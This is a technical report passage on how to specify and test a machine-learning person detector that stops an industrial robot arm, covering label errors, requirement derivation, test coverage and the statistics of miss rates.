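Penquitt and colleagues looked for unlabelled people in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels. Three annotators per image drew boxes around anyone not yet marked. In a separate search, annotators first placed a point on each person and then drew the boxes. The first method produced 2,833 boxes and the two combined produced 3,078, so the first missed about 245 candidates.

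After other people had checked the boxes, the team counted 384 errors in the original labels. Annotators had missed 228 pedestrians and drawn badly fitting boxes around another 156. These counts include only pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, outside KITTI's ignore regions, with a soft label of at least 0.5. Under stricter or looser conditions, the number of missed pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, so a count of label errors is hard to interpret without the rule that defines an error.

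Software can speed up the search for labelling errors by comparing a detector's output with the labels and showing reviewers the differences. In the KITTI study, this found many errors with less work than redrawing all the boxes. But up to 44 per cent of the pedestrians missing from the labels remained undiscovered, and up to 66 per cent under looser conditions, mainly because the software could propose only people a detector had found. If both the annotator and the detector miss a worker in an unusual posture, that worker will remain unlabelled in the test data.

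Annotators should search the test images without seeing any detector's output. The EuroCity team banned automated help because it could favour certain detectors in later comparisons. Annotators may also approve a tool's proposals without properly checking them, as one expert told Saeeda and colleagues in an interview. The hall's motion detector can help choose sequences to search again, but it will miss people who keep still.

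### How companies write and check the instructions

*Automotive Perception Software Development* draws on interviews with 19 people at five companies and a workshop with 25 participants from industry. In the workshop's vote on annotation problems, consistency received the most votes and pixel precision none. One interviewee said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same specification differently, so they gave one type of object different classes in different images. For the arm, a box two pixels too wide matters much less than a rule that only half the annotators apply to crouching workers.

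Longer instructions do not necessarily help. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand a guide. Another said that annotators often did not know what their labels were for and could do better if they knew. The guide for the arm can state the labels' purpose in a sentence: "The robot arm stops for the people you mark, and anyone you leave out may be hit." A few pages of pictures from the hall can show the difficult cases.

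*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper based on the same 19 interviews, reports that practitioners recommend testing a labelling guide on a small sample before using it for a whole dataset. The paper also reports that one team had cut its manual checks from 10 to 5 per cent of the labels, and that an interviewee estimated that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly the first time. These are individual accounts from the car industry, so they show possible problems but not how common each one is.

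The instructions also need reviewers. The *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* project formally inspected its data specification. Each reviewer first read it alone, using a checklist and an assigned point of view, and then the group met to discuss the problems. For the arm, the reviewers could include a safety engineer, an annotator and someone who works in the hall.

### Settling disputes

Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes that a majority vote can correct. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a picture in which four of five annotators labelled one person a pedestrian and another a cyclist, while the fifth did the reverse, probably by mixing up the two people. A vote is less suitable when the image is unclear, because two of the five annotators may correctly notice a boot that the other three miss.

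The builder can use the following procedure.

1. Two annotators label each test image independently. A third person compares the results, including people whom only one of them marked.
2. If the answers differ, all three look at the neighbouring images and the other cameras.
3. If they then agree, they correct the label. If they still cannot tell what the object is, they record "can't tell" and count it as a person.
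4. If they know what the object is but not whether it counts, the safety engineer decides and adds the case to the guide. Until then, it counts as a person.
5. The database keeps every original answer, the final label, the reason and the version of the guide.

The original answers remain useful after the decision. If the detector later misses a worker, the builder can check whether annotators also found similar cases difficult. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the version number shows which images to recheck. An interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study could not trace which annotation version had caused a problem, because nobody had recorded it.

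### Relabelling after a change

The work needed to apply a new definition depends on what the annotators recorded. Suppose a humanoid robot starts working in the hall every day and the builder decides to stop counting it as a person. If annotators labelled such robots "humanoid robot", software can reclassify them all at once, but if they used "person", somebody has to find every one again.

Other changes require new boxes. If the first guide told annotators to leave out carried objects and the definition now includes them, no software rule can supply the missing outlines. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took about 44 seconds per box when drawing boxes directly. At that rate, redrawing the 7,532 boxes in Kurzidem and colleagues' test set would take about 92 hours. The builder can reduce this time by searching the tags for images with carried objects, but should also check a random sample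 of the other images in case annotators forgot the tag.

Rushed relabelling can make the data worse. Penquitt and colleagues asked eleven people the single question "Is this a pedestrian?" in their cheapest check, which introduced several hundred new errors. They conclude that poor-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. New labels need the same independent checks as the old ones.

Before retraining, the builder should test the existing detector against the new labels. Suppose the detector missed 40 of 1,000 people under the old definition, and the new definition adds 50 people sitting on vehicles. If the detector misses 20 of them, its miss rate rises from 4.0 per cent to 60/1,050, or 5.7 per cent, although the detector has not changed. If the builder skipped this test and the retrained detector missed 5 per cent, retraining would seem to have made it worse, when it had reduced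 the miss rate on the new labels from 5.7 per cent to 5 per cent.

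## Writing requirements that the detector can be tested against

A tester can use good labels to count misses, but needs a requirement to decide whether the detector has passed. The requirement must state which misses count, in which conditions, and how many are acceptable. For the robot arm, it has to follow from SR01, the top-level requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker must be improbable.

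### From the collision to the detector

Engineers call this derivation "decomposition". They split a system requirement into requirements for the parts, so that the system meets its requirement if every part meets its own. Kurzidem and colleagues describe this step as "non-trivial" for learned components. For the arm, the decomposition could go as follows, using the earlier example figures.

1. The arm must have stopped before anyone can touch it.
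2. Stopping takes 400 of the 700 milliseconds that a hand needs to get from the edge of the detection zone into the arm's reach, which leaves 300 for detection.
3. The cameras take an image every 100 milliseconds. Suppose the network needs 50 milliseconds per image and the stop signal another 20. If a hand enters the zone just after one image, the results from the next two images arrive after 170 and 270 milliseconds. The third result arrives after 370, which is too late.
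4. The detector therefore has two images in which to find the hand. If the control logic stops the arm after a single detection, one success is enough. If the logic waits for two detections in a row to avoid false stops, the detector must succeed both times.

If the detector misses a hand in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the arm stops too late in 1 per cent of approaches under the first rule and in 19 per cent under the second. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive images, which would bring the two figures closer together, but the miss rate the detector needs still depends on the stopping rule.

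The other parts need requirements too, including the presence sensor for workers who don't appear on any camera. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* notes that conventional backups like this can allow engineers to set less strict requirements for the learned part.

### Rewriting "a sufficiently low miss rate"

The Fraunhofer project's requirement for the detector itself amounts to a sufficiently low miss rate within the operating conditions. Two competent testers could apply this requirement to the same recordings and disagree about whether the detector meets it.

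| Open point | Possible readings | Choice for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Trained staff, upright people, anyone | Anyone covered by the written definition |
| Where | Whole image or detection zone | Detection zone |
| By when | At some point or in time to stop | Within 300 ms of entry |
| Unit of counting | Image, person or approach | Approach |
| "Within the operating conditions" | On average or in each condition | In each listed group of conditions |
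| "Sufficiently low" | Whatever the tester considers low | A limit set before the test |

With these choices, the requirement becomes a short list.

1. When any part of a person enters the detection zone and at least one camera shows it, the camera system shall report a person within 300 milliseconds.
2. The report shall continue without a break until the whole person has left the zone.
3. Each entry into the zone counts as one approach. An approach counts as a miss if the system breaks rule 1 or 2, however many images show the person.
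4. The share of missed approaches shall not exceed the stated limit in any listed group of postures, clothing, visibility and light, including when one camera has failed.
5. A separate presence sensor shall stop the arm for anyone in the zone whom no camera shows.

The limit in rule 4 has to follow from the required performance level. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) gives PL d as the common requirement for collaborative robots. That is two grades stricter than the PL b that Kurzidem and colleagues chose for their detector.

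Rule 2 covers cases where the system detects a worker on entry but loses them when they kneel. Rule 4 prevents good results for walking workers from hiding bad results for kneeling ones.

Rule 1 asks for a report, not for an accurate box, because a badly placed box still stops the arm.

### The pedestrian crossing and its successors

This way of writing requirements comes from research on self-driving cars. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts with a requirement for the whole car, that it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives the detector's requirements from it. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it, miss each of them in at most one frame in five, and place each within 50 centimetres of their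 true position.

They gave a reason for each figure, so other people can check the figures and find errors. For the 50 metres, they assumed that a car travelling at 60 km/h slows by 20 km/h every second, and concluded that it needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 metres. Fifty metres is the distance it would cover in that time without braking. The error is on the safe side, since it leaves the car an extra second and a half to react.

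The one-in-five rule does not state the length of the sequence. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of video contain 300 frames, so the rule permits 60 misses. If these were consecutive, the detector would miss the pedestrian for two seconds. Gauerhof and colleagues allowed occasional misses because the next component in their car ignores changes that last a single frame. The robot arm's logic might not, so its builder cannot simply copy the rule.

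The team also wrote two robustness requirements. The detector must perform as required throughout the operating conditions and after defined component failures, such as scratches on the lens. Another fourteen requirements concerned the data. When the team checked a public set of street videos against them, it found no fog, no running pedestrians and nobody with an umbrella, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on these videos missed 29 per cent of pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, averaged over a range of false-detection rates, and 47 per cent of those between 50 and 75 pixels. The team reported that the data did not meet the requirements, and did not change the requirements to fit.

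AMLAS, from the same university group in York, turned this approach into a general method in 2021. Engineers first state what the learned component must do for the system to be safe, in words that would also apply to conventional software. They then translate this into measurable requirements, which must cover performance (how often the component is right) and robustness (how much its surroundings may vary).

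The method also includes a check on the requirements themselves. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that exactly meets them and see whether it is safe. For the robot arm, the simulated detector would respond as late and miss as many people as the requirements allow. If the simulated arm then hit workers more often than SR01 permits, the requirements would be wrong, and even a detector that met them all would be unsafe.

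The requirements for SMIRK, the emergency braking system mentioned earlier, adapt the York requirements for country roads and close part of the gap in the one-in-five rule. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, the system must detect a pedestrian within 80 metres in at least four images. This fixes the window over which misses are counted, but the system may still miss the pedestrian in all five images in the remaining 1 per cent of sequences. In that half second, a worker's hand could move a metre towards the arm.

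SMIRK's requirement of 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres also shows how a number can be copied without a reason. The team took the figure from an example in AMLAS that only illustrated how to phrase such a requirement, so it has no link to the danger of hitting a pedestrian. Accuracy is also hard to test here because the usual formula includes true negatives, or correct reports that nothing is there, which the team says have no meaning for a detector that draws boxes. SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent misses within 50 metres is much easier to test.

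A formal review of SMIRK's specification led to two new requirements, one for pedestrians of any size and one for pedestrians of any appearance. But the requirement on posture still covers only upright people. The arm's builder should ask reviewers to compare the requirements with the definition of a person clause by clause, since a group missing from the requirements will probably be missing from the tests too.

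Engineers can also derive numerical requirements from the hazard. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, outlines how to do this for stop signs. The engineer decides how many missed signs are tolerable per 1,000 miles, estimates how many signs the car will pass, and calculates how often the detector may miss a single sign. The engineer then determines how many times the car must detect each sign to stop in time. In Hawkins's example, the detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames.

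This last step can hide a sign that the detector missed entirely. If a car passes twenty signs, each visible for the same number of frames, the detector can miss one sign in every frame where it appears and still reach 95 per cent. A detector could miss a worker lying on the floor in the same way, so the requirement for the arm counts approaches rather than frames.

The example then combines the limits on misses, false detections and position errors into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Hawkins points out that the developer has to justify that this score satisfies all three limits. For the arm, keeping the limits separate is simpler, because fewer false stops should never make up for a missed worker.

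Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the research in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found that AMLAS gives no detailed guidance on how to structure a requirement or judge whether it is good enough. The criticism is more credible because Hawkins is also the first author of AMLAS. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also warn that high recall (the share of persons found) does not by itself mean a system is safe.

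They suggest adding a satisfaction argument to each link between requirements to explain why meeting the lower one is enough to meet the higher one. The two-image calculation for the arm is such an argument. If someone later halves the cameras' rate to five images per second to save computing power, the first result may take 270 milliseconds and the second 470, leaving the detector one chance instead of two. The written argument would make this easy to notice.

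### Human judgement as the standard

Robustness requirements often demand that a detector work "in all lighting conditions" without stating how dark is too dark. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision to set the limit. Under its rule, a change to an image that does not affect people's judgement should not affect the network's either.

To apply the rule, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. Theirs runs from 0 to 1 and builds on an existing formula, visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives:

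visible change = 1 − VIF

If people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image, the value is 0. The researchers used a checklist of computer vision hazards to select eight kinds of change: colour shifts, contrast, blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, image compression and noise.

In an online experiment, about 2,000 people judged whether pictures shown for a fifth of a second contained a car. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each kind of change. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers for the main set of photographs. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

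The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by visible change and found the point where people began to do significantly worse than on the originals. This point was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter. Up to these limits, a network has to meet two requirements.

- **Correctness:** its accuracy on the altered images must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Consistency:** it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is barely visible. This test needs no labels.

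High correctness doesn't guarantee high consistency. Of seven networks tested on compressed images, one came second for correctness and last for consistency.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some failed clearly, including one whose accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed. Other failures are weak evidence against the network. With added noise, the accuracy of a network called ResNet50 fell by only 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. A network passed only if the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less. With that much variation, ResNet50 would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would have put its accuracy above 100 per cent. Larger batches of test images would have reduced the variation and made the test fairer.

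The builder of the arm could repeat the experiment with pictures from the hall and the question "Is there a person?" The published limits do not apply to these pictures, since even for cars the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers used a set of low-resolution pictures. The effort is modest, because 5,000 judgements of altered images at a fifth of a second each take less than 17 minutes of viewing time.

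### Where human performance is too low a bar

Both requirements compare a network with itself. A detector that misses half the workers in clear images can meet the correctness requirement by missing half of them in dim images too, and a detector that never reports anyone is consistent. The rule therefore works only with an absolute limit on misses, such as the one in rule 4.

The limits also reflect the weaknesses of human observers, who might miss the worker behind the carried box too. If a worker in grey overalls kneels in front of a grey machine, most participants might no longer see anyone after a small loss of contrast. The limit would then be set at that contrast, and the detector would not be required to detect the worker at any lower contrast.

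A glance at one photograph is a low standard for this system, because the arm has three cameras and their depth images may show a raised shape where the colour image shows only grey. Comparing only how well the detector and a person see also leaves out how the person can respond to poor visibility. Hawkins's stop-sign example requires the detector to do at least as well in fog as a competent driver, but a competent driver who can see little will slow down. A detector that sees equally well is as safe only if the machine slows down too.

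Occlusion needs separate tests, because the measure of visible change suits effects such as blur and noise, not a crate in front of a worker's legs. The builder can still use human judgement as a minimum by requiring the detector to find any worker whom people can see in the image. A worker whom people cannot see in the image is still a person under the definition, so either the detector or the presence sensor has to stop the arm.

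### Starting from an incomplete specification

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, assumes that developers will refine their requirements as they learn more about the system. Fraunhofer IKS is adapting the document's life cycle for factories and warehouses. Developers write initial requirements, collect data, choose and train a model, measure its performance and look for ways to reduce the remaining risk. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. Monitoring continues after the machine enters service.

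Kurzidem and colleagues say it is impossible to derive definite requirements for the model's performance at the outset. They also treat the operating conditions as provisional, and extend them when a factor that seemed irrelevant turns out to affect the detector.

For the arm, the first version of the requirements might list standing, walking and crouching workers. A trial then shows that the detector misses the mechanic on the wheeled board. The team adds this posture, records more examples, and retrains and retests the detector. If it still misses the mechanic, the team needs another measure, such as a sensor near the floor.

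Unlike trial and error, the life cycle has rules. According to Hawkins's summary, developers must trace each refined requirement to a higher one or to a known weakness, and justify it as reasonable. They must also tell the team responsible for the whole system if the AI fails to meet a requirement or meets it in only some of the conditions.

### When requirements follow the results

A team that is allowed to revise its requirements can keep revising them until the detector passes. The published methods allow this. In Kurzidem and colleagues' life-cycle diagram, requirements that cannot be fulfilled "must be re-negotiated with stakeholders", and under AMLAS engineers may also reconsider requirements after a failed test. By then the project has usually spent most of its money, and everyone involved wants the detector to pass.

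Banning revisions would be worse, because the first figures are partly guesses. If measurements show that the arm stops in 250 milliseconds instead of 400, the builder can allow 450 milliseconds for detection without reducing safety. The detector then has three images in which to find the hand.

The objection is justified when the team narrows the requirement without reducing the danger. Suppose the detector misses 12 of 1,000 approaches, and 10 of these misses are among the 100 approaches by kneeling workers. If the team removes kneeling from the operating conditions, the miss rate falls from 1.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent (2 in 900), even though the detector is the same and people in the hall still kneel.

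SMIRK's developers made a restriction of this kind. The network that rejects unfamiliar images to prevent needless braking was very unreliable on close-up images, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They documented this, and the system runs only in a simulator, but a real car would need some other protection against needless braking at that distance.

The builder can keep requirements from being weakened to suit the detector by limiting what the detector team may change. The team cannot change SR01 or the definition of a person, and only the engineer responsible for the safety of the whole machine can approve a weaker requirement for the detector. Each such change requires a named measure to cover the added risk, such as a light curtain or a slower arm, and that measure needs its own test. The record includes the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and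 the detector's results under both wordings.

The detector must then pass the new requirement on recordings that its developers have not seen. Otherwise, the developers could word the requirement to fit the misses they already know about. In Hawkins's car example, people outside the development team create the final test data, and in SMIRK's, engineers from a different company led the testing. If no other measure can protect kneeling workers, the original requirement stays and the detector has failed it.

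## Planning test coverage for a class without sharp edges

The requirements for the robot arm set a limit on missed approaches in every listed group of postures, clothing, visibility and light. To check them, the tester needs a plan that states which conditions to combine and how many approaches to record. Nobody can test every combination, and any list of conditions will be incomplete.

### What a coverage figure measures

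Coverage is the share of a stated list that the tests include. Testers divide the operating conditions into dimensions, such as posture and lighting, and give each dimension a set of values, such as kneeling or dim light. If the plan lists eight postures and the recordings include six of them, posture coverage is 75 per cent. Testers can also count pairs of values, such as kneeling in dim light.

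Leaving a condition off the list of those to be tested does not lower the coverage figure. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) gives an example with a network that marks railway track in images. The dataset covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.71 per cent. The weather in the test images included sun, rain and cloud, but not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to these images, the network's score for marking the right areas fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. The coverage figure did not reflect this weakness because none of the 714 pairs included fog. A single image is enough to cover a pair, so even full coverage may mean only one image of each.

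*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that De Gelder and colleagues introduced for driving data. The first is the share of the listed operating conditions that the recordings cover. The second is the share of the recordings that the list covers, so it is better at exposing gaps in the list. If reviewers sort 500 recorded approaches to the robot arm and ten fit no entry, the list covers 98 per cent of the recordings, and reviewers can use the other ten to see what to add. This works only for conditions that someone has recorded, so it would not have exposed the missing fog until the recordings included a foggy day.

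The tester also has to check that the recordings reflect how often each condition occurs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, puts this check before the search for missing combinations. Data added to correct the proportions change which combinations the dataset contains, so an earlier search would no longer be valid.

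### Pairs, triples and all 8,640 combinations

Suppose the plan for the production hall lists eight postures, five levels of occlusion, six types of clothing, four lighting states, three carried loads and three camera positions. The tester examines each camera separately, in case something blocks the other two. This gives 8 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 8,640 combinations.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than covering every combination. The tester chooses combinations so that every pair of values from two different dimensions occurs in at least one test. The six dimensions have 341 such pairs, and each test contains 15 of them. The plan needs at least 48 tests, because eight postures and six types of clothing form 48 pairs and each test can include only one of these.

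In a plan with exactly 48 tests, each pair of posture and clothing appears with only one of the five levels of occlusion, so the plan includes 48 of the 240 possible triples of posture, clothing and occlusion. If the detector misses only workers who are kneeling, half hidden and dressed in grey overalls, the plan has a one in five chance of including that triple. Covering all triples takes at least 240 tests, and covering every group of four values takes at least 960.

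According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work criticised combinatorial testing for lacking a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. For the arm, testing three-way combinations of posture, clothing and occlusion is a sensible minimum, because each can remove some of the features the detector uses, and the detector may miss a person only when all three combine. Pairs may be enough for the other dimensions.

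### Why a 1 per cent miss rate takes 299 trials

Testing a combination once shows only that the detector does not always fail there. To estimate how often it fails, the tester needs repeated trials. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of recording *n* independent approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, *n* must be large enough that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

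0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

Rounding up gives 299 approaches per combination. Testing all 8,640 combinations this way would take 2,583,360 approaches, or almost five years at one a minute, day and night.

To be likely to pass, a detector must be much better than the limit. One that misses 0.5 per cent of approaches, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 approaches without a miss. A plan that allows one miss needs 473 approaches. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending a failed test until the result is acceptable would make the stated confidence wrong.

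The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. At ten images a second, a camera records 299 images of one worker in half a minute, but they show the same body in the same clothes against the same background. A network that finds the worker in one image will probably find them in the next, so the 299 images provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Testing a few people many times has a similar weakness. Suppose the detector always misses 3 per cent of people, perhaps because of their build, and always finds everyone else. Ten volunteers each approach the arm 30 times. The chance that none of them belongs to the 3 per cent is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, so the test would probably record no misses in 300 approaches, although the true miss rate is three times the limit. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that improper use of statistics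 in safety work can be "dangerously misleading".

The tester should therefore vary the people, days and walking paths, and report how many different people took part and how many approaches they made. If everyone who works in the hall takes part, the result does not depend on who volunteered, but it does not cover visitors or new staff.

Testing is more practical if the requirement limits the miss rate for each posture and each type of clothing, rather than for each combination. If the tester spreads 2,392 approaches evenly, each of the eight postures gets 299, and each value in the other dimensions gets more. If the approaches are independent and the detector misses none, the miss rate is below 1 per cent for every listed value, averaged over the other test conditions. At one approach a minute, this takes about 40 hours. The evidence for particular combinations is much weaker. Kneeling in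 grey overalls, for example, would get about 50 approaches, which even without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 6 per cent.

### What each way of choosing tests can show

Besides covering combinations, testers can choose tests by risk, by stated limits or by where they expect the detector to fail. The choice affects what they can conclude if they find no misses.

| Method | How the tester chooses | What a test without misses supports |
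|---|---|---|
| Pairs or triples | Includes each listed pair or triple at least once | No listed pair or triple causes a miss every time |
| Exposure and severity | Tests common and dangerous situations most often | A limit on the average miss rate for the assumed mix of situations |
| Boundary cases | Tests just inside and outside each stated limit | Correct behaviour at the points tested |
| Defect-based testing | Looks for inputs likely to reveal a suspected weakness | The weakness did not appear in these tests |
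| Search for failures | Changes scenes step by step to make failure more likely | The search found nothing with the variables and time it had |

*Exposure and severity.* *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) distributes tests of self-driving cars to minimise the risk of accidents in a new environment. For the arm, suppose 2 per cent of approaches involve kneeling. If the tester records 1,000 approaches in their natural proportions, only 20 involve kneeling, and even if the detector misses none of them, its miss rate for kneeling workers could still be almost 14 per cent. If the risk assessment treats missing a kneeling worker as ten times as serious, because the head is within the arm's reach, the tester can give these approaches ten times the weight. About 170 of the 1,000 approaches then involve kneeling, enough to show a miss rate below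 1.8 per cent if the detector misses none. To estimate the average miss rate in the hall, the tester has to convert the results back to the natural proportions.

*Boundary cases.* Programmers often make mistakes at limits, such as writing "more than" instead of "at least", so tests with a hand just inside and just outside the detection zone are a good check of the arm's programmed logic. A neural network has no written limit between crouching and standing, and the posture it detects worst may lie in the middle of a category. Boundary tests of the detector should also include borderline cases from the definition of a human, such as a mannequin or a person sitting on a vehicle.

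In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) argue that the step from a list of named objects to test cases is unstructured. They replace the objects with cubes of different sizes and record whether the simulated vehicle crashes or stops safely. Cubes could similarly be used to find the smallest object the arm's any-object sensor detects, but they cannot test whether a network recognises people.

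Sahu and Carlan adapted defect-based testing from conventional software testing, where a good test is one likely to reveal a defect. The tester chooses a possible weakness in the data, such as missing weather conditions, and measures it. If the data fall short, the tester adds new examples and runs the network on them. A drop in performance suggests the new examples have exposed a defect, and the tester then moves on to another possible weakness. In their test of a stop-sign detector, adding artificial snow raised the miss rate from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent.

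The method can also favour unrealistic tests. Sahu and Carlan altered images to produce activity patterns in the network that the dataset had not produced. The network missed 98.33 per cent of the signs in these images, but that matters only if similar images can occur on a road. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking this for images made to deceive a network. For the arm, a person should look at each failure on an artificial image before anyone counts it as a defect.

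In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) searched for failures in AI systems that describe the inside of a car. Their program renders a scene from a list of features, such as the driver's height and the lighting, and scores the system's answers. It then changes or recombines the scenes with the worst scores, favouring scenes that differ from earlier ones.

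In the most favourable comparison, which ignored minor errors, the model failed in 15.2 per cent of the scenes from the search and 1.5 per cent of randomly chosen scenes. When any wrong answer counted as a failure, the same model failed in 60 per cent of the scenes from the search and 38 per cent of the random ones. Neither search figure estimates how often the system would fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures. The search also could not find problems caused by anything missing from its list of features.

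The same caution applies to the test set that Kurzidem and colleagues expanded by looking for situations in which detectors struggle. They recommend keeping a library of such triggering conditions for use in other projects. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but a detector's miss rate on it may be much higher than in everyday work. A builder needs one set of recordings for finding failures and another, with situations in known proportions, for estimating how often failures occur.

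### Staged scenes and mannequins

Staged scenes with real people are the best basis for estimating the miss rate, but people who know they are in a test may kneel more neatly than a worker looking for a dropped screw. Recordings of ordinary work in the hall can show whether the staged postures are realistic.

When a mannequin has to replace a person, whether the test is valid depends on the sensor. SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023) covers one adult and one child mannequin meant to represent real pedestrians to cameras, lidar and radar at 76 to 78 GHz. This doesn't show that a thermal camera would detect them, because a mannequin at room temperature gives off little more heat than its surroundings.

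The German test principles for construction machines, DGUV's *GS-BAU-71* (2026), refer to ISO 19206-2, a standard for the pedestrian dummies used in road vehicle tests. These dummies are designed to look like pedestrians seen from a car, so they may not look like workers seen from the ceiling. The builder can check this by putting a volunteer and the dummy in the same posture and place, and comparing how often the detector finds each.

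### Do results from artificial images carry over to real people?

Simulation can change one factor at a time, which Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* as using artificial data as a probe. If only the lighting changes between two rendered scenes, the lighting must have caused any difference in the result. The researchers add that such conclusions are only as good as the simulation, and that some real-world variation may be impossible to anticipate.

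*Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan, 2026), a study from the German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), measured how far results on generated images can differ from results on real ones. It started with photographs of hands at a circular saw and used an image generator to change only the hands, adding items such as gloves, jewellery and tattoos. A detector trained on real photographs scored 0.867 out of 1 on the real test set, 0.740 on images of real gloves and 0.394 on the generated images. The score fell by 0.473 on the generated images and 0.127 on the real gloves, so the generated test overstated the drop by a factor of about 3.7.

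Some of this difference may arise because the detector appears to have been trained on 911 images of real gloved hands but no generated ones, and because the generated test also included jewellery and tattoos. A builder therefore cannot use the factor of 3.7 to correct other results.

In *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing tool to test how well a detector found hands in altered images. They chose the changes from a description of the saw's operating conditions. Generated cut-resistant gloves reduced the share of hands found by 27 percentage points, heavy sawdust by 39 and low light by 20. These results are good reasons to test real gloves and sawdust, but they do not show how many real hands the detector would miss.

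Artificial tests can also make a detector look too good. The detector in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) was trained only on artificial images of assembly objects. It found 98.54 per cent of the objects in further images of the same kind, but only 75.49 per cent in 53,569 real images, where its miss rate was about 17 times as high. A detector may learn peculiarities of the image generator, so the builder should not use the same generator for training and testing.

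Sorokin and Friedl made a more direct comparison by rebuilding 53 of their rendered scenes in a real car with three participants. The system's outputs for the rendered and real versions agreed in 89 per cent of cases, counting each feature separately. Most of this agreement could come from easy features, so it does not show how many of the rendered failures also occurred in the real car. If the system were wrong on 6 per cent of the features in each version, and never on the same ones, its outputs would still agree in 88 per cent of cases.

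Image generators can also change what a scene shows. Sorokin and Friedl tried several to make their rendered scenes more realistic, but the generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint. According to *PEDRA* (2025), pedestrians in generated video often vanish while walking or merge with one another. If the original label still records a person who has vanished, the test will count a miss when the detector correctly finds no one.

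Objects other than people need realistic images too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports that simulated training data were especially limited in their examples of non-pedestrians. A simulated hall may contain twenty clean crates but no coat hanging on a pillar, so tests in it will underestimate the number of false stops.

For the robot arm, the tester can use artificial images to find suspected weaknesses and then stage the same situations with real people. Only the real approaches should count towards the 299. Artificial images may be more useful for training. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained first on real and generated images together and then on real ones alone, the score on real gloves rose from 0.740 to 0.921. They did only three training runs per method, so chance could explain the improvement.

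### Estimating how much the list leaves out

No test can reveal every unlisted kind of case, but the rate at which new kinds appear in the hall shows roughly how many are still to come. Suppose reviewers sort 500 recorded approaches into kinds, such as "kneeling behind a pallet in a winter coat", and find 12 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

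chance that the next approach is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / approaches recorded = 12/500 = 2.4 per cent

To see why, imagine that any one of the 500 approaches had come last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other recorded approach was of that kind, which is true of 12 of the 500.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses this estimate to judge how much of a system's future use its data do not cover. It also splits overall accuracy into a part for well-covered cases and a part for poorly covered ones, and misses can be split the same way. If the arm's detector misses 0.5 per cent of approaches of known kinds and 20 per cent of new kinds, its overall miss rate is 0.976 × 0.5 + 0.024 × 20 = 0.97 per cent. The new kinds make up 2.4 per cent of approaches but account for about half of the misses.

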